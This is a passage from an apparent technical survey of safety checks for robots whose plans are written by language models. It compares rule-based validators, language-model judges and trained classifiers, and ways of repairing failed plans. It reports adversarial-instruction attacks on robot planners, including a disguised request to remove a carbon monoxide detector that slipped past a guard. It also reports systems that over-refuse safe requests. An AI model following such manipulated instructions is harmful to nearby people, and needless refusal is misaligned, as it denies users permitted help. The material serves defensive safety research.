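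They also tested how much the trusted model's step-by-step reasoning contributes, using adversarial instructions in the office building. The share of trials that ended in an unsafe plan was 4.3% with reasoning and 12.8% without it. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, increased the rate without reasoning to 25.7% but had no effect with reasoning. Writing the constraints is evidently the difficult part, and a cheaper model that skips the reasoning could lose much of the benefit.

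Each check takes only one call to the language model and about 4,300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). However, a plan that passes at the start may need another check partway through, because the rules depend on the graph. In one test on a real wheeled robot, the graph contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint about people and let the robot explore. Once it detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them. Across 35 harmful requests on this robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of adversarial instructions from 100% to zero.

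The robot completed all of the safe requests, with or without RoboGuard. This is limited evidence that RoboGuard avoids false rejections, because there were only ten safe requests for each type of setting and few came close to breaking a safety rule. Most were requests to look at something, such as "Inspect the plant" or "Find me a place to sit". A better test would include requests that are safe but look risky, such as bringing a knife to someone who is chopping vegetables.

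Nearly all the actions were driving or looking, so the results support rules about places and people more than rules about how the robot handles objects. Even for places, the monitor checks only the actions listed in the plan. Das and colleagues address this limitation by expanding each action into routes. Taheri and colleagues later found that RoboGuard's constraints could be incomplete or incorrect for long instructions that mix safe and harmful parts.

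### A gate for the request and a contract for the plan

RoboGuard compares a finished plan with its rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before planning starts. Obi and colleagues argue that checking constraints only "catches what the researcher or engineer thought to check for", and that some requests should never reach the planner.

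Their system, SafeGate, first has a language model look for hazards under 12 headings. These combine three levels of information (the command alone, then the scene, then the person the robot is serving) with four types of hazard:

- physical, such as burns and cuts
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational, where the task exceeds what the robot can safely do
- consequential, where the action goes well but leaves a danger behind, such as a bag on the stairs

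The model also lists missing facts that could matter, such as the age of the person who asked for a hot drink. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library that people have written. From there, fixed rules make the decision, and the first one that applies wins:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the request.
2. If nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
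3. If a hazard has no template, stop until someone writes one.
4. If a critical fact is missing, ask the user.
5. If the model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask the user.
6. Otherwise, authorize the request.

For an authorized request, the templates produce a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. For the cup of water, these might be:

| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
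| Invariant | in every state | no metal in a running microwave |
| Guard | just before a particular action | before toggle_on, someone has inspected the cup's contents |
| Abort condition | must never become true; stops the robot | smoke is coming from the microwave |

The planner receives the contract as part of its prompt. A verifier then checks the resulting plan with Z3, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together. If a condition fails, the verifier reports the condition and the step where it failed. A monitor checks the same conditions while the robot runs. Once the monitor halts the robot, no later action can restart it.

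Each of the three conditions applies to one state at a time. "Switch the hob off before leaving" works as a guard on goto because the graph records whether the hob is on. A rule that depends on something the robot did earlier works only if the graph stores that event, as it does with "contents inspected". The contract also cannot directly require that something happens eventually.

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 written commands. They compared it with RoboGuard, with SELP, a planner that derives LTL constraints from the command, and with two language models that simply received a prompt:

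| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |

SafeGate was the only system to block every unsafe command and still authorize more than 90% of the safe ones. But the comparison is somewhat biased in SafeGate's favor, because the same team wrote the template library and ran the benchmark, and the benchmark used RoboGuard to judge commands when it was built to judge plans. The benchmark's 39% figure therefore can't be compared with RoboGuard's own 2.3%.

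The table also leaves out ambiguous commands, for which the right response is to ask. For example, a robot may be told to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom when nobody has recorded what the bottle contains. If the robot doesn't ask, it may deliver the wrong thing. SafeGate asked, or stopped because a template was missing, for 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, while GPT-4o did not go ahead with 91.3% of them.

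In 30 simulated household scenarios, each with a hazardous task, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorized 28. A system that refused all tasks would have had the same result as SafeGate.

Neither test measured the contracts, because the benchmark ended at the gate's decision and SafeGate let none of the simulated tasks go ahead. The contracts were used only in trials on a real robot, after which Obi and colleagues call the invariants "a useful runtime shield". This may well be right, but it is their impression, as they give no numbers from those trials.

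### Who writes the rules

In most of these systems, a designer writes the general rules and a language model or program fits them to the scene. The general rules still depend on the robot's job. For a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. With the new rules, the share of adversarial instructions that led to unsafe behaviour fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

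Safety standards are a natural source of rules. Obi and colleagues draw on ISO 13482 and on ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment for machinery. In ISO 12100, harm arises from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to a hazard. A knife in a closed drawer is a hazard, and a hazardous situation arises when a child opens the drawer. Most safety rules therefore need a condition about people as well as one about objects.

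What Obi and colleagues took from the standards was their conceptual framework, mainly the types of hazard. They wrote the templates themselves. Someone who wanted to do the same for the kitchen could work like this:

1. Take a type of hazard from the standard, such as heat.
2. List the actions that could expose someone to it, such as handing over a cup of hot water.
3. Write the condition using attributes in the graph.
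4. Write one short plan that should fail and one that should pass, and run both.

The third step often reveals a gap in the schema. The kitchen schema has no attribute for temperature, so nobody can write a rule against giving a child a scalding drink until someone adds that attribute. The fourth step would have caught the faulty hob rule if one of the test plans had started with a person cooking.

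The main standard for factories is ISO 10218, on industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Many of its requirements are numeric limits on speed, force and the distance between robot and person, so they belong mostly in the robot's controller and protective equipment. A requirement to keep people out of a work area while the robot is running could become a graph condition, as long as the system can reliably detect people there.

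Using a standard as a source of rules also falls well short of complying with it. Yang and colleagues had an expert confirm each formula with the functional-safety standard 61508 in mind, but they considered compliance outside the scope of their work.

### When rules conflict

A plan must satisfy every rule joined with "and", so if two rules contradict each other, no plan can pass. Suppose one rule forbids stopping in a passage and another forbids carrying a hot drink past a person. If a robot carrying a hot drink meets someone in a passage, it can neither wait nor go forward, and if turning back means passing someone else, it has no legal move.

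When the rules are loaded, a program can detect an outright contradiction by testing whether any sequence satisfies the combined formula. This matters for RoboGuard's guarantee because an unsatisfiable specification leaves the robot no safe behaviour to fall back on. The program must repeat the test each time the graph changes to catch contradictions that arise only in certain scenes.

When a rule conflicts with the request, the safe response is usually to stop. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the constraints made the task impossible. Their Safety Chip aborted without entering an unsafe state, while the planners that had the constraints only in their prompts tried to finish the task and violated the constraints.

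In Taheri and colleagues' system, a language model judges which parts of an instruction are legitimate, and the system then drops any safety rule that would make a legitimate part impossible. This prevents a badly written rule from disabling the robot, but one mistaken judgment can also remove a good rule. For rules that protect people, it seems wiser to refuse the task and have a person review the rule.

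Ranking the safety rules would settle many conflicts between them. RoboGuard's formula gives all safety rules equal weight, so leaving an exit partly blocked counts the same as hitting someone. SafeGate grades each hazard from negligible to critical, and the same grades could decide which rule takes priority.

### Hazards nobody listed

SafeGate's third rule sensibly stops the robot when a hazard has no template, but it works only if the language model detects the hazard. If the model misses the spoon and no template covers metal, SafeGate allows the request.

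The rule also relies on the user to write the missing template. A user who wants a hot drink is probably not the best person to write formal conditions for an unfamiliar hazard, and has a reason to make them lenient. It would be safer to have someone else review a draft.

General principles such as "never physically harm anyone" cover more situations than a library of rules, but they depend on what the model infers from them. RoboGuard's difficulty with the hammer shows how that inference can fail.

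For the most dangerous actions, turning the rule around is often simpler. Instead of forbidding metal, the microwave rule can require that everything inside has an entry confirming that it is microwave-safe:

```
G (on -> all_contents_confirmed_safe)
```

A rule that lets the robot heat only objects confirmed as safe to heat stops it from heating a sealed jar, a foil lid or a whole egg, even though nobody wrote a specific rule about any of them. The drawback is more false rejections, since the robot will refuse to heat a new mug until somebody has confirmed its entry in the knowledge graph.

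## Choosing between a program and a language model as the judge

In most of the checks described so far, a program compared the plan with the graph and the rules. A language model could do this instead, or a trained classifier, which is usually a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples.

The eleven-action plan for warming water leaves the spoon in the cup. A program rejects the plan if someone has written the rule about metal and recorded that the spoon is there. A language model that receives the same facts as text will probably reject it too, even without the rule. A classifier gives the plan a risk score that depends on whether its training examples included anything similar.

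| | Program | Language model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can miss | hazards with no rule, or with no recorded fact | facts in a long prompt; links between distant steps | faults unlike those in its training data |
| Same verdict each time | yes, for the same plan, graph and rules | not guaranteed | normally, until somebody retrains it |
| Time | often milliseconds | one or more model calls, often seconds | little, if the model is small |
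| Evidence for an auditor | the rule, the facts and the step that failed | a written explanation, which may not be the real cause of the verdict | a score, sometimes one per step, without a reason |

A program can catch many invalid actions with little computation. On 38 tasks planned by four different models, the filter in *SAGE* made no language model calls and blocked 206 actions that would have broken a precondition.

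A program's verdict also doesn't depend on how good the planner is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) illustrates this with Blocksworld, a simple planning problem about stacking blocks. A symbolic validator tests each of GPT-4's plans against the rules and the goal, so the robot runs only valid plans, however many invalid ones GPT-4 writes. But the plans are valid only according to those rules, which can be complete for Blocksworld but never for a kitchen.

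### Flight rules in a drone classifier's prompt

An early system put a graph of rules into a language model's prompt. Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?*, had GPT-4o turn written commands into Python code for a simulated drone. Before the code ran, another version of GPT-4o classified it as safe or unsafe.

The team further trained (fine-tuned) this classifier on 100 code snippets written by GPT-4o. They labelled half of the snippets safe and half unsafe by the rules of Australia's civil aviation authority, which include a maximum altitude of 120 m and a distance of at least 30 m from people. They wrote the rules as triples, such as (Drone, must_not_fly_higher_than, 120_meters), turned the triples into sentences, and put these in the prompt with examples of unsafe code.

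They then tested the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned version on 80 snippets, with and without the rules from the graph:

| Classifier | Unsafe snippets caught (of 40) | Safe snippets blocked (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 8 | 45% |
| GPT-4o with rules | 16 | 0 | 70% |
| fine-tuned GPT-4o | 28 | 22 | 57.5% |
| fine-tuned GPT-4o with rules | 28 | 12 | 70% |

With the rules, the original model caught four times as many unsafe snippets. For the fine-tuned model, the only improvement was a drop in false rejections from 22 to 12. Althobaiti and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model with these rules "can ensure that drone operations obey local authorities' regulations". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 12 of 40 unsafe snippets that the classifier let through.

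The results also varied by rule. With the rules in the prompt, both versions of GPT-4o classified all eight altitude snippets correctly, but the original couldn't recognise code that flew the drone too close to a crowd.

### Why this is different from querying the graph

The graph in this system holds rules but no facts about the scene. Nothing queries it, and it is only text by the time the classifier runs.

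In one of the team's own examples, the command is "Fly upward 40 meters", the code adds 40 to the drone's current altitude, and the classifier answers "safe". That answer is right if the drone is near the ground but wrong if it is already at 100 m. The printed prompt contains the rules and the code but not the altitude, which the classifier needs to check the limit. A program would look up the altitude, add 40 and compare the result with the 120 m limit.

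The triples would need to be changed before a program could use them. In (Drone, must_maintain_distance_from, People_30_meters), the number is part of a name. That is fine for producing a sentence, but a program needs the 30 as a value it can compare with a measured distance.

The classifier gives an auditor almost no evidence for its verdict, because its prompt requires a one-word answer with no explanation. A query that returned "planned altitude 140 m, limit 120 m" would be far easier to check.

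### VerifyLLM's formula and what it contributes

Adding formal logic doesn't necessarily make the judge a program. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, have a language model translate the task into LTL before a language model checks the plan. For making tea, the formula is:

```
F(heat_water) & F(add_tea) & F(serve)
```

The formula requires each of the three things to happen at some point. A standard library checks its syntax, but the system doesn't run it as a monitor. Instead, the system takes the proposition names from the formula and puts them in a prompt, together with one action from the plan and up to five actions on either side. The language model then decides whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or add a missing step. Even if the system did run the formula as a monitor, it would accept a plan that serves the tea before heating the water, because F doesn't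 constrain the order.

To find out what each part contributes, Grigorev and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, with Claude as the judge. They compared the resulting plans with reference plans for household tasks:

| Version | Similarity to reference (0 to 1) | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 0.183 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| without the LTL formula | 0.178 | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
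| without the language model's check | 0.072 | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |

Removing the formula made hardly any difference. The numbers in the last row match those for the unchecked plans from the small model Llama 3.2 1B, so the formula alone seems to have changed nothing. The paper calls both parts critical, but its results support that only for the language model.

The choice of model mattered much more. With Llama 3.2 1B as the judge, there were still 15.12 order errors per plan, and missing actions rose to 11.18.

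None of these measures assesses safety, and they measure quality only crudely. The order-error measure compares the plans position by position, so one extra step near the start can make every later step count as wrong. After all the checking, the plans still lacked about ten of the reference actions.

The language model sees only a short window of the plan, which is another weakness for checking safety rules. Suppose the robot switches on a hob and leaves the kitchen ten actions later. When the model judges the departure, it can no longer see the action that switched on the hob. A monitor for the hob rule would still be in its "waiting" state, however long ago that action was. A longer window isn't an easy fix, since seven actions gave worse results than five in the paper's tests.

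### SAFER and SafePlan

Another approach is to have a separate language model check the plan for safety. Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) do this in SAFER, the system they describe in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*. One model writes the plan, and a safety agent reads it with a list of safety rules and returns feedback for a revision. They split the work because a long task leaves too little room in one prompt for both the task's history and the safety rules.

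SAFER also uses a language model as a judge, which checks the final plan against 15 risk criteria and counts the violations. The criteria cover problems such as invalid handoffs and robots working too close together. On 40 tasks for teams of up to three types of robot, adding the safety agent to GPT-4o reduced violations by 47%. The plans still averaged 17 to 20 violations per task in each of the five scenes.

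With DeepSeek-R1, the reported reduction was 77.5%, but the baseline was GPT-4o without SAFER. The figure therefore combines the effect of the safety agent with that of a different and probably stronger planner.

The larger problem is that language models both gave the feedback and did the scoring. If the feedback model and the judge both overlook a hazard, it isn't counted. Language models often favour their own output when grading answers. Khan and colleagues report that their judges didn't, but they show no data for this. SAFER also adds two model calls to every step, so a long task needs many more calls.

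*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025), from the team that later built SafeGate, goes further in writing the safety conditions down. A language model first screens the command at the levels of society, the organization and the individual. If the command passes, the model writes invariants, preconditions and postconditions for the task. To pick up an object, for instance, the robot must be at the object, not already be holding it, and have the skill to pick things up. These conditions guide the model that writes the robot's code, and a language model then checks the code against them up to three times.

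In SafePlan, a language model both writes the conditions for checking a plan and applies them, although a program could test many of them. Taheri and colleagues object that the checks only compare the plan with a specification that has not been screened for safety, so any errors in the specification carry through to every later stage.

The team tested the screening stage on 621 commands, 127 of them safe:

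| Model | Unsafe commands accepted, before and after | Safe commands accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% → 7.1% | 100% → 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% → 6.3% | 100% → 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% → 7.7% | 100% → 57.5% |

The drop in unsafe commands is large, but most households would not keep a robot for long if it refused between 29% and 43% of safe commands. The screening was also weakest on commands to assist people, where it arguably matters most. The Gemini 1.5 Pro version still accepted 28.9% of the unsafe commands in that category.

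The code check is harder to assess. It was tested on only 18 simulated tasks, which the team chose because language models tend to fail them, and correctly blocking faulty code counted as a success. On the tasks about which objects are in the scene, two of the three models scored 100% by blocking everything.

### A trained verifier of plan graphs

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, use a trained classifier, although their plans are for software tools and not for robots. The graph is also of a different kind. Its nodes are the steps of the plan, and its links show which step follows or depends on which. A graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a graph, produces three kinds of score:

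- how plausible the whole plan is
- how likely each step is to use the wrong tool
- how likely each link is to skip a necessary step

Real plans rarely come with labels for their errors, so the team added errors to correct plans. Their software replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted steps, or merged several steps into one, so the team knew where each error was.

When the score for the whole plan is too low, a language model may edit the risky parts. The table compares this with other checks, using GPT-4o as the planner. It shows the share of plans that exactly matched the reference after one round of correction:

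| Check | AI tools | Everyday services | UltraTool (a larger tool set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.2% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| the language model reviews its own plan | 31.2% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| a program tests explicit constraints | 34.8% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

Self-review made the plans worse on all three sets. The trained verifier was clearly better than the explicit constraints on two sets, perhaps because a wrong tool can still accept the right type of file, and about equal on the third.

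The same training method could work for a kitchen. Deleting pick_up(spoon_1, cup_1) from a safe plan would produce an unsafe one with a known error. But somebody has to think of a hazard before creating examples of it, and could then usually write a rule instead.

### What a language model can add

The best argument for a language model is that nobody can list every hazard. One of SafePlan's examples is the request "Place this basketball on grandma's seat." Both objects exist, and the robot can carry the ball to the seat. A library of safety rules is unlikely to mention basketballs, but a language model can infer that someone might sit down without looking. It can also handle vague requests, such as "make the kitchen safe for the baby", which must be turned into specific conditions before a query can match them.

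Some evidence suggests that language models catch errors that simple rules miss. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models look for mistakes in 100 recorded household tasks. The models found 68% to 80% of the faulty or missing actions, compared with 22% for a rule-based baseline. Between 85% and 100% of the actions they flagged were real errors, compared with 71% for the rules.

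This counts in favour of language models, but it doesn't test the kind of validator described here. The action sequences came from people operating a simulated robot, so most of the actions had presumably run already. The errors were mainly irrelevant, redundant or missing steps, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. Few of these errors are dangerous, and a precondition check would miss most of them.

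### Shared errors

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the planner. If the planner overlooks a spoon, a judge that uses the same model may well overlook it too.

Using another company's model as the judge helps, but that model may still make some of the same errors as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap is also greater among more accurate models, so it may not go away as models improve.

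Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, with *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

which matches the figure that Hossain and colleagues give. Ten votes for "safe" are therefore worth about three and a half.

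A different type of trained judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" on grading written work. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with confidence.

These studies aren't about robots, and Farag and colleagues' results with Qwen3-32B suggest that a model can catch some of its own planning errors when it judges one action at a time. A program can also be wrong, but its errors come from missing rules and bad data, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the planner.

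### Persuasion and varying verdicts

A planner often explains its plan, and the explanation can mislead a judge that reads it. If the planner writes "the cup is empty, so it is safe to heat", a language model may accept this without checking the contents. Hao and colleagues argue that a fluent description can lead a language model to mistake a plausible plan for a correct one. In their example, every step sounds fine, but two image files are swapped, so each goes to the wrong tool. They use this argument to support a graph-based verifier, but their experiments don't isolate the effect. How often it happens with robot plans is an open question.

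An easy precaution is to give the judge only the parsed actions and the relevant facts from the graph, without the planner's text. RoboGuard similarly withholds the user's instruction from the model that writes its rules.

A language model may also give different verdicts on the same plan. Setting the temperature to zero, as the drone team did, reduces this variation, but a provider can still change the model without changing its name. Replacing one model with another can also change how strict the check is. In Hariharan and colleagues' single-pass test, DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a correct action but missed 32% of the errors, while o4-mini missed 20% and raised some false alarms. An auditor therefore needs the exact model version, the full prompt and the answer, and may still be unable to reproduce the verdict.

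### Dividing the work

A reasonable design gives each judge the part that it is good at:

1. A program checks the facts, the preconditions, the routes and every listed rule. If it rejects the plan, the plan doesn't run.
2. If the plan passes, a language model looks for further hazards. For each one it must name the action and the objects involved.
3. A program confirms that those objects are in the graph and looks for a rule that covers the hazard. If the deciding fact is unknown, the robot inspects the object or asks a person.
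4. If no rule covers a serious hazard, the robot stops and a person decides whether to add one.

The language model can reject plans that the program accepts, but it can't overturn the program's rejections. Suppose the program misses 10% of unsafe plans and the model misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 3% of unsafe plans get past both, and if the errors overlap completely, 10% do. If the model could overturn the program's rejections, at least 30% would get through, because any unsafe plan the model missed would pass even if the program had rejected it.

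This rule will sometimes block a safe plan. For instance, the program may reject a wooden spoon because the knowledge graph lists spoons as metal by default, and the language model may be right to disagree. The solution is to look at the spoon, correct its entry and run the check again. If the language model could overrule the program, a planner could get a steel spoon into the microwave by describing it as wooden.

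The model's objections shouldn't block plans automatically either, because the robot could then refuse as many safe requests as SafePlan did. This is why, under the third item, the robot finds out more first.

This is a design argument, since none of these teams tested all three judges on the same graph and plans. The closest working example is SafeGate, in which a language model proposes hazards and fixed rules make the decision. Its results were much better than SafePlan's, but the two systems were tested on different benchmarks. Although both come from the same team, they also treat missing information differently. SafePlan permits anything it doesn't find to be forbidden, while SafeGate asks about critical unknowns. According to Obi and colleagues, SafeGate also records which rule produced each decision and which hazards or unknowns triggered it, so an auditor can trace a refusal.

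SAFER applies the same division to movement. Its safety agent proposes constraints in words, such as keeping an arm away from users, and software turns them into control barrier functions, which are mathematical limits that the robot's controller enforces. In a single demonstration with two robots, the arm moved back when a person approached, and the language model didn't have to notice the person in time.

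The division can also fail when the language model writes an incorrect formula. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests to such an error. A language model's formulas should therefore only add to the rules that people have approved, not replace any of them.

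## Responding to a failed check

A rejection stops an unsafe plan, but the person who asked for warm water still has none. The right next move depends on why the plan failed:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | no safe plan can meet it, or the planner has used up its attempts | "Microwave this soup in its sealed tin" |
| Repair by fixed code | the failed condition has only one sensible correction | the plan leaves the microwave running, so a program adds toggle_off(microwave_1) |
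| Return the error to the planner | several corrections are possible | there is no jug, so the water could come from the sink or from a bottle |
| Complete only the safe part | the request contains separate tasks, and only some are harmful | "Warm the water, and leave the hob on under the empty pan" |
| Ask a person | the answer depends on a fact the robot can't observe, or on a preference | nobody has recorded whether cup_1 is microwave-safe |

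Rejection is the fallback for all the others. A system without it has to run something when the repairs fail.

### What an error message should contain

A useful message gives the step that failed, the condition it violated and the facts at that point in the plan. For the closed microwave, it might be:

```
Step 4, put_in(cup_1, microwave_1), failed.
Condition: the door of microwave_1 must be open.
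Current facts: the door is closed; the robot holds cup_1;
opening a door needs an empty hand.
```

Without the last two facts, the planner would probably insert open(microwave_1) just before step 4, when the robot's only hand is full. The test messages in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), which are for a robot moving on a grid, have the same three parts: the number of the faulty step, the position at that moment and the reason the move is invalid. *SAGE* adds a fixed code for each type of violation, such as NoFindBeforePick, which software can use to choose between the responses in the table.

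Telling a model what is wrong with its plan may help only slightly more than telling it that the plan failed. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model's first plan was right on 40 of 100 problems. When the checker VAL told the model only whether each plan was valid, the model solved 37 of 50 problems (74%). It solved 43 of 50 (86%) when VAL also described the first error, and the same number when VAL listed all the errors. Most of the gain came from letting the model try again. Detailed feedback also reduced the average number of attempts from 5.4 to 4.2.

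The error message must be correct, which is a reason to have a program write it. *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that feedback from a language model with an ordinary prompt was often plausible but wrong. In one case, the feedback corrected a ball's location when the error was in the robot's location. Ordinary names probably matter too. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that even with VAL's feedback, GPT-4 did poorly on a version of Blocksworld that disguises the usual words.

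### The kitchen plan, round by round

Suppose the validator stops at the first failure, and the planner corrects only what the message mentions. The navigation software takes the shortest route, and the graph lists cup_1 as microwave-safe. The original seven-action plan then goes through these rounds:

| Round | Failed step | Violated condition | Current facts | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
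| 1 | 2. pick_up(cup_1, shelf_1) | cup_1 is on shelf_1 | cup_1 is on kitchen_table | pick up the cup from kitchen_table |
| 2 | 3. fill(cup_1, jug_1) | jug_1 exists | no jug_1; sink_1 supplies water | fill the cup at sink_1 |
| 3 | 4. put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) | door is open | door is closed; hand is full | open the microwave before picking up the cup |
| 4 | 6. toggle_on(microwave_1) | door is closed | door is open; hand is empty | close the door first |
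| 5 | 7. toggle_on(microwave_1) | no metal in a running microwave | spoon_1 is metal and is in cup_1 | move the spoon to the table before picking up the cup |
| 6 | 10. pick_up(cup_1, microwave_1) | door is open | door is closed; power is on | switch off the microwave, then open it |
| 7 | 13. goto(living_room) | no wet floor on the route | the shortest route uses the corridor; the hall is dry | go to the hall first |
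| 8 | none | | | the plan passes |

The final plan has 14 actions:

1. goto(kitchen)
2. open(microwave_1)
3. pick_up(spoon_1, cup_1)
4. put_on(spoon_1, kitchen_table)
5. pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table)
6. fill(cup_1, sink_1)
7. put_in(cup_1, microwave_1)
8. close(microwave_1)
9. toggle_on(microwave_1)
10. toggle_off(microwave_1)
11. open(microwave_1)
12. pick_up(cup_1, microwave_1)
13. goto(hall)
14. goto(living_room)

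The correction in round 3 causes the failure in round 4, so a validator that rechecked only the corrected step would miss that failure. The spoon isn't flagged until round 5, because the plan doesn't break the safety rule until it puts the cup in the microwave and starts the microwave.

### Repairs that need no language model

Some of these corrections follow directly from the failed condition. If toggle_on needs a closed door and the door is open, a program can insert the close action itself. Wang and colleagues do this in GAVEL, where the program inserts a drive to an object that is too far away to grasp, or a drive to the container and an open action if the object is in a closed container. Only errors with no such correction go back to the planner, up to five times. The program keeps a list of the plans it has tried and stops if an edit leads back to one of them, so it can't keep opening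 and closing the same door.

They compared the two kinds of repair on 100 simulated household tasks, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the planner:

| Response to a failed check | Tasks completed | Model calls per task | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.8% | 1.0 | 9.2 s |
| return the error to the planner | 55.4% | 3.4 | 27.6 s |
| repair by fixed code | 67.7% | 1.0 | 9.2 s |
| both | 88.8% | 1.7 | 15.0 s |

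With the larger Qwen3-8B, each method alone reached about 76%, and the two together reached 91.8%. The full system also helped stronger planners. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%, with almost no extra planning time. These results are good, but they measure task completion in a symbolic simulation, not how often the repaired plans were dangerous.

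An automatic repair can introduce a new hazard. A rule that opens any closed container in the way would also open a hot oven, so inserted actions must also pass the safety rules. While editing a plan, GAVEL ranks candidates by whether they can run, then by whether they meet the goal, and then by whether they are safe, which is a questionable order for a robot near people. The printed algorithm also has no branch for refusing. After the planner's five calls, it goes on to execution even if no plan has passed, although the software may differ.

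Repairs can also be limited to part of the plan. *SAGE* divides a task into two to five sub-goals, and when one fails, the language model rewrites only the rest of that sub-goal. On new tasks with one failure injected during execution, this took 1.18 model calls on average, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrite the whole plan. All the methods recovered every time. But the procedure printed in the paper checks only the rewritten part, not the sub-goals that follow it, so a conflict like the one in round 4 could go undetected until the robot reached it.

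*LOGIV* avoids this. It keeps the actions that the failure doesn't affect and works backwards through them from the goal to find what the repair must achieve. Then it validates the repair together with the actions it kept. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026), which is about construction robots, a language model makes the smallest edit that removes the violations, and a short log lists the constraints behind the edit.

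### VeriGraph's loop and its limit on errors

Ekpo and colleagues use only the planner for repairs. When an action in a batch of up to three violates a constraint, the valid actions before it stay in the plan, and the planner uses the error message and the updated graph to continue from there.

Keeping the valid actions saves work, but it also commits the planner to its early choices. If the kitchen plan has the robot pick up the cup before opening the microwave, that action is valid and stays in the plan. The planner can't go back and open the door first, so it has to add an action to put the cup down.

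A language model may keep proposing the same invalid action, so the loop stops after a set number of errors. With a limit of 2, the system solved only 20% of the test tasks. Limits of 3, 5 and 10 gave 85%, 80% and 90%. The drop from 85% to 80% suggests that the differences among the higher limits are mostly noise. Ekpo and colleagues chose 5 to balance accuracy and speed.

The error count resets after every batch without a violation, so it limits consecutive errors, not the total. A planner that moved a plate to the counter, back to the table and to the counter again would break no constraint and could go on forever. An overall limit would prevent that, but it can't be too low. The kitchen plan needs seven corrections, so a total limit of five errors would end the repair at the spoon.

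As printed, the algorithm also returns the accepted actions in the same form whether the planner has finished or reached the limit. The software therefore has to compare the end state with the goal before the robot moves. Otherwise, the robot might run a partial plan that ends with toggle_on(microwave_1).

### How repair can satisfy the letter of a rule

According to *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), much of the gain from repair loops comes "from having enough guesses and a sound verifier". Repeated guessing is fine for puzzles whose rules are complete. In a kitchen, where the rules have gaps, a loop that runs until the validator accepts a plan can end with one that passes only because a rule is missing.

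A small calculation shows the effect. Let *g* be the chance that a new plan is safe and accepted, and *u* the chance that it is unsafe and accepted anyway. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the loop ends with an unsafe plan within *n* attempts is

*u* / (*u* + *g*) × (1 − (1 − *u* − *g*)ⁿ).

With *g* = 8% and *u* = 2%, the chance of accepting an unsafe plan is 2% for one attempt and 13% for ten. If no safe plan exists, *g* is zero, every accepted plan is a false acceptance, and the chance of accepting one within ten attempts is 18%. Retrying therefore does the most harm on the requests that most deserve a refusal.

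In the kitchen example, the planner might respond to the rule about metal by heating the water on the hob. The spoon would still be in the cup, and no rule would cover whether the cup can stand the heat. In one of Taheri and colleagues' tests, a request presented as a routine audit called for the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet, which silently disables it. The language model in RoboGuard had written a rule against switching the detector off, but none against removing it, so the plan passed.

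One remedy is to review plans that have already passed. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) uses a language model as a "common sense supervisor" to look for implicit problems in a valid plan, such as a mess the robot leaves behind. For example, it might request a step that closes the fridge after the robot takes out a beer. The supervisor can also miss problems, but its review at least covers the purpose of the task.

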